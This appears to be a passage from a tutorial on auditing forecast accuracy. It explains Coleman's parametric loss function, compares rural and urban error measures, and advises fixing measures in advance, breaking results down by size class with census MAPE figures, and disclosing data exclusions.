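Some forecasts have no single purpose. Coleman suggests asking an impartial user how bad various errors would be, and fitting this formula to the answers:

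loss = |F − A|^p × A^q

The power p controls how quickly the loss grows with the error, and q controls how much less the same error matters in a larger place. The user rates each combination of error and actual value from 0% (completely unacceptable) to 100% (perfectly accurate), and the loss is 100 minus the rating. A regression on the logarithms then gives p and q.

Suppose a user assigns a loss of 10 to an error of 100 cases in a county with 1,000 cases, and a loss of 1 to the same error in a county with 100,000 cases. The actual value is a hundred times larger in the second county and the loss is a tenth as large, so q is −½. If doubling the error doubles the loss, p is 1.

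Several familiar measures are special cases of the formula:

| p | q | Loss | Rural average | Urban average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | absolute error | 25 | 1,300 |
| 1 | −½ | absolute error / square root of actual value | 2.5 | 19.7 |
| 1 | −1 | absolute percentage error, as a fraction | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −1 | squared error / actual value | 6.5 | 420 |

The rural group does worse only on percentage error, and only narrowly. With p at 1, changing q from −1 to −0.95 makes the urban average higher, at 0.46 against 0.42. A user would therefore conclude that the rural counties got the worse forecasts only if what they cared about was very close to percentage error.

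For allocating resources, Coleman recommends the squared error divided by the actual value. But this loss still counts an error in the total, so the share loss fits a fixed budget better.

### What an audit should report

Coleman warns that forecasters can easily manipulate p and q to make their forecasts look better. An auditor who picks a measure after seeing the results has the same opportunity. Yowell and Devine fixed their measures beforehand and describe the full set as an accuracy profile, in which each measure captures a different aspect of accuracy.

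The auditor should name the main measure, explain its purpose, and publish the others next to it. Coleman notes that if several losses rank the forecasts in the same order, the choice among them doesn't matter. If the rankings differ, as they do for the four counties, the auditor should say which counties cause the difference.

**Results by size class.** An overall average can hide the pattern in every class. *Evaluation of 2000 Subcounty Population Estimates* compares estimates for incorporated places, such as cities and villages, with those for minor civil divisions, such as towns and townships:

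| Population in 1990 | MAPE, incorporated places | MAPE, minor civil divisions |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes | 12.1% | 12.7% |
| Under 100 | 36.4% | 34.7% |
| 1,000 to 2,499 | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| 100,000 or more | 4.6% | 3.5% |

Minor civil divisions have a higher MAPE than incorporated places overall, but a lower MAPE in all ten size classes, including the seven not shown here. Their overall MAPE is higher because 12% of them had fewer than 100 people, compared with 5% of incorporated places. Similarly, the MAPE was 19.5% in North Dakota and 4.9% in Massachusetts, but more than 94% of North Dakota's places had fewer than 1,000 people.

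The auditor should define the classes by a population known before the forecast period, as the Census Bureau does when it groups places by their population in the previous census. A breakdown by growth can also help. In counties that grew by at least 50% in a decade, the MAPE of the Bureau's estimates fell from 6.61% in 2000 to 3.59% in 2010, a much larger improvement than in the average county.

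For each rule that removes data, the auditor should state the reason for it, whether it depends on the outcome, and how many places and residents it removes from each group. The auditor should also report the main results with and without those places wherever the measure allows it.

For the four counties, the auditor would report that the 100-case minimum excluded R1, which has 0.7% of all residents but a third of rural residents. The rural MAPE is 35% with R1 and 20% without it.
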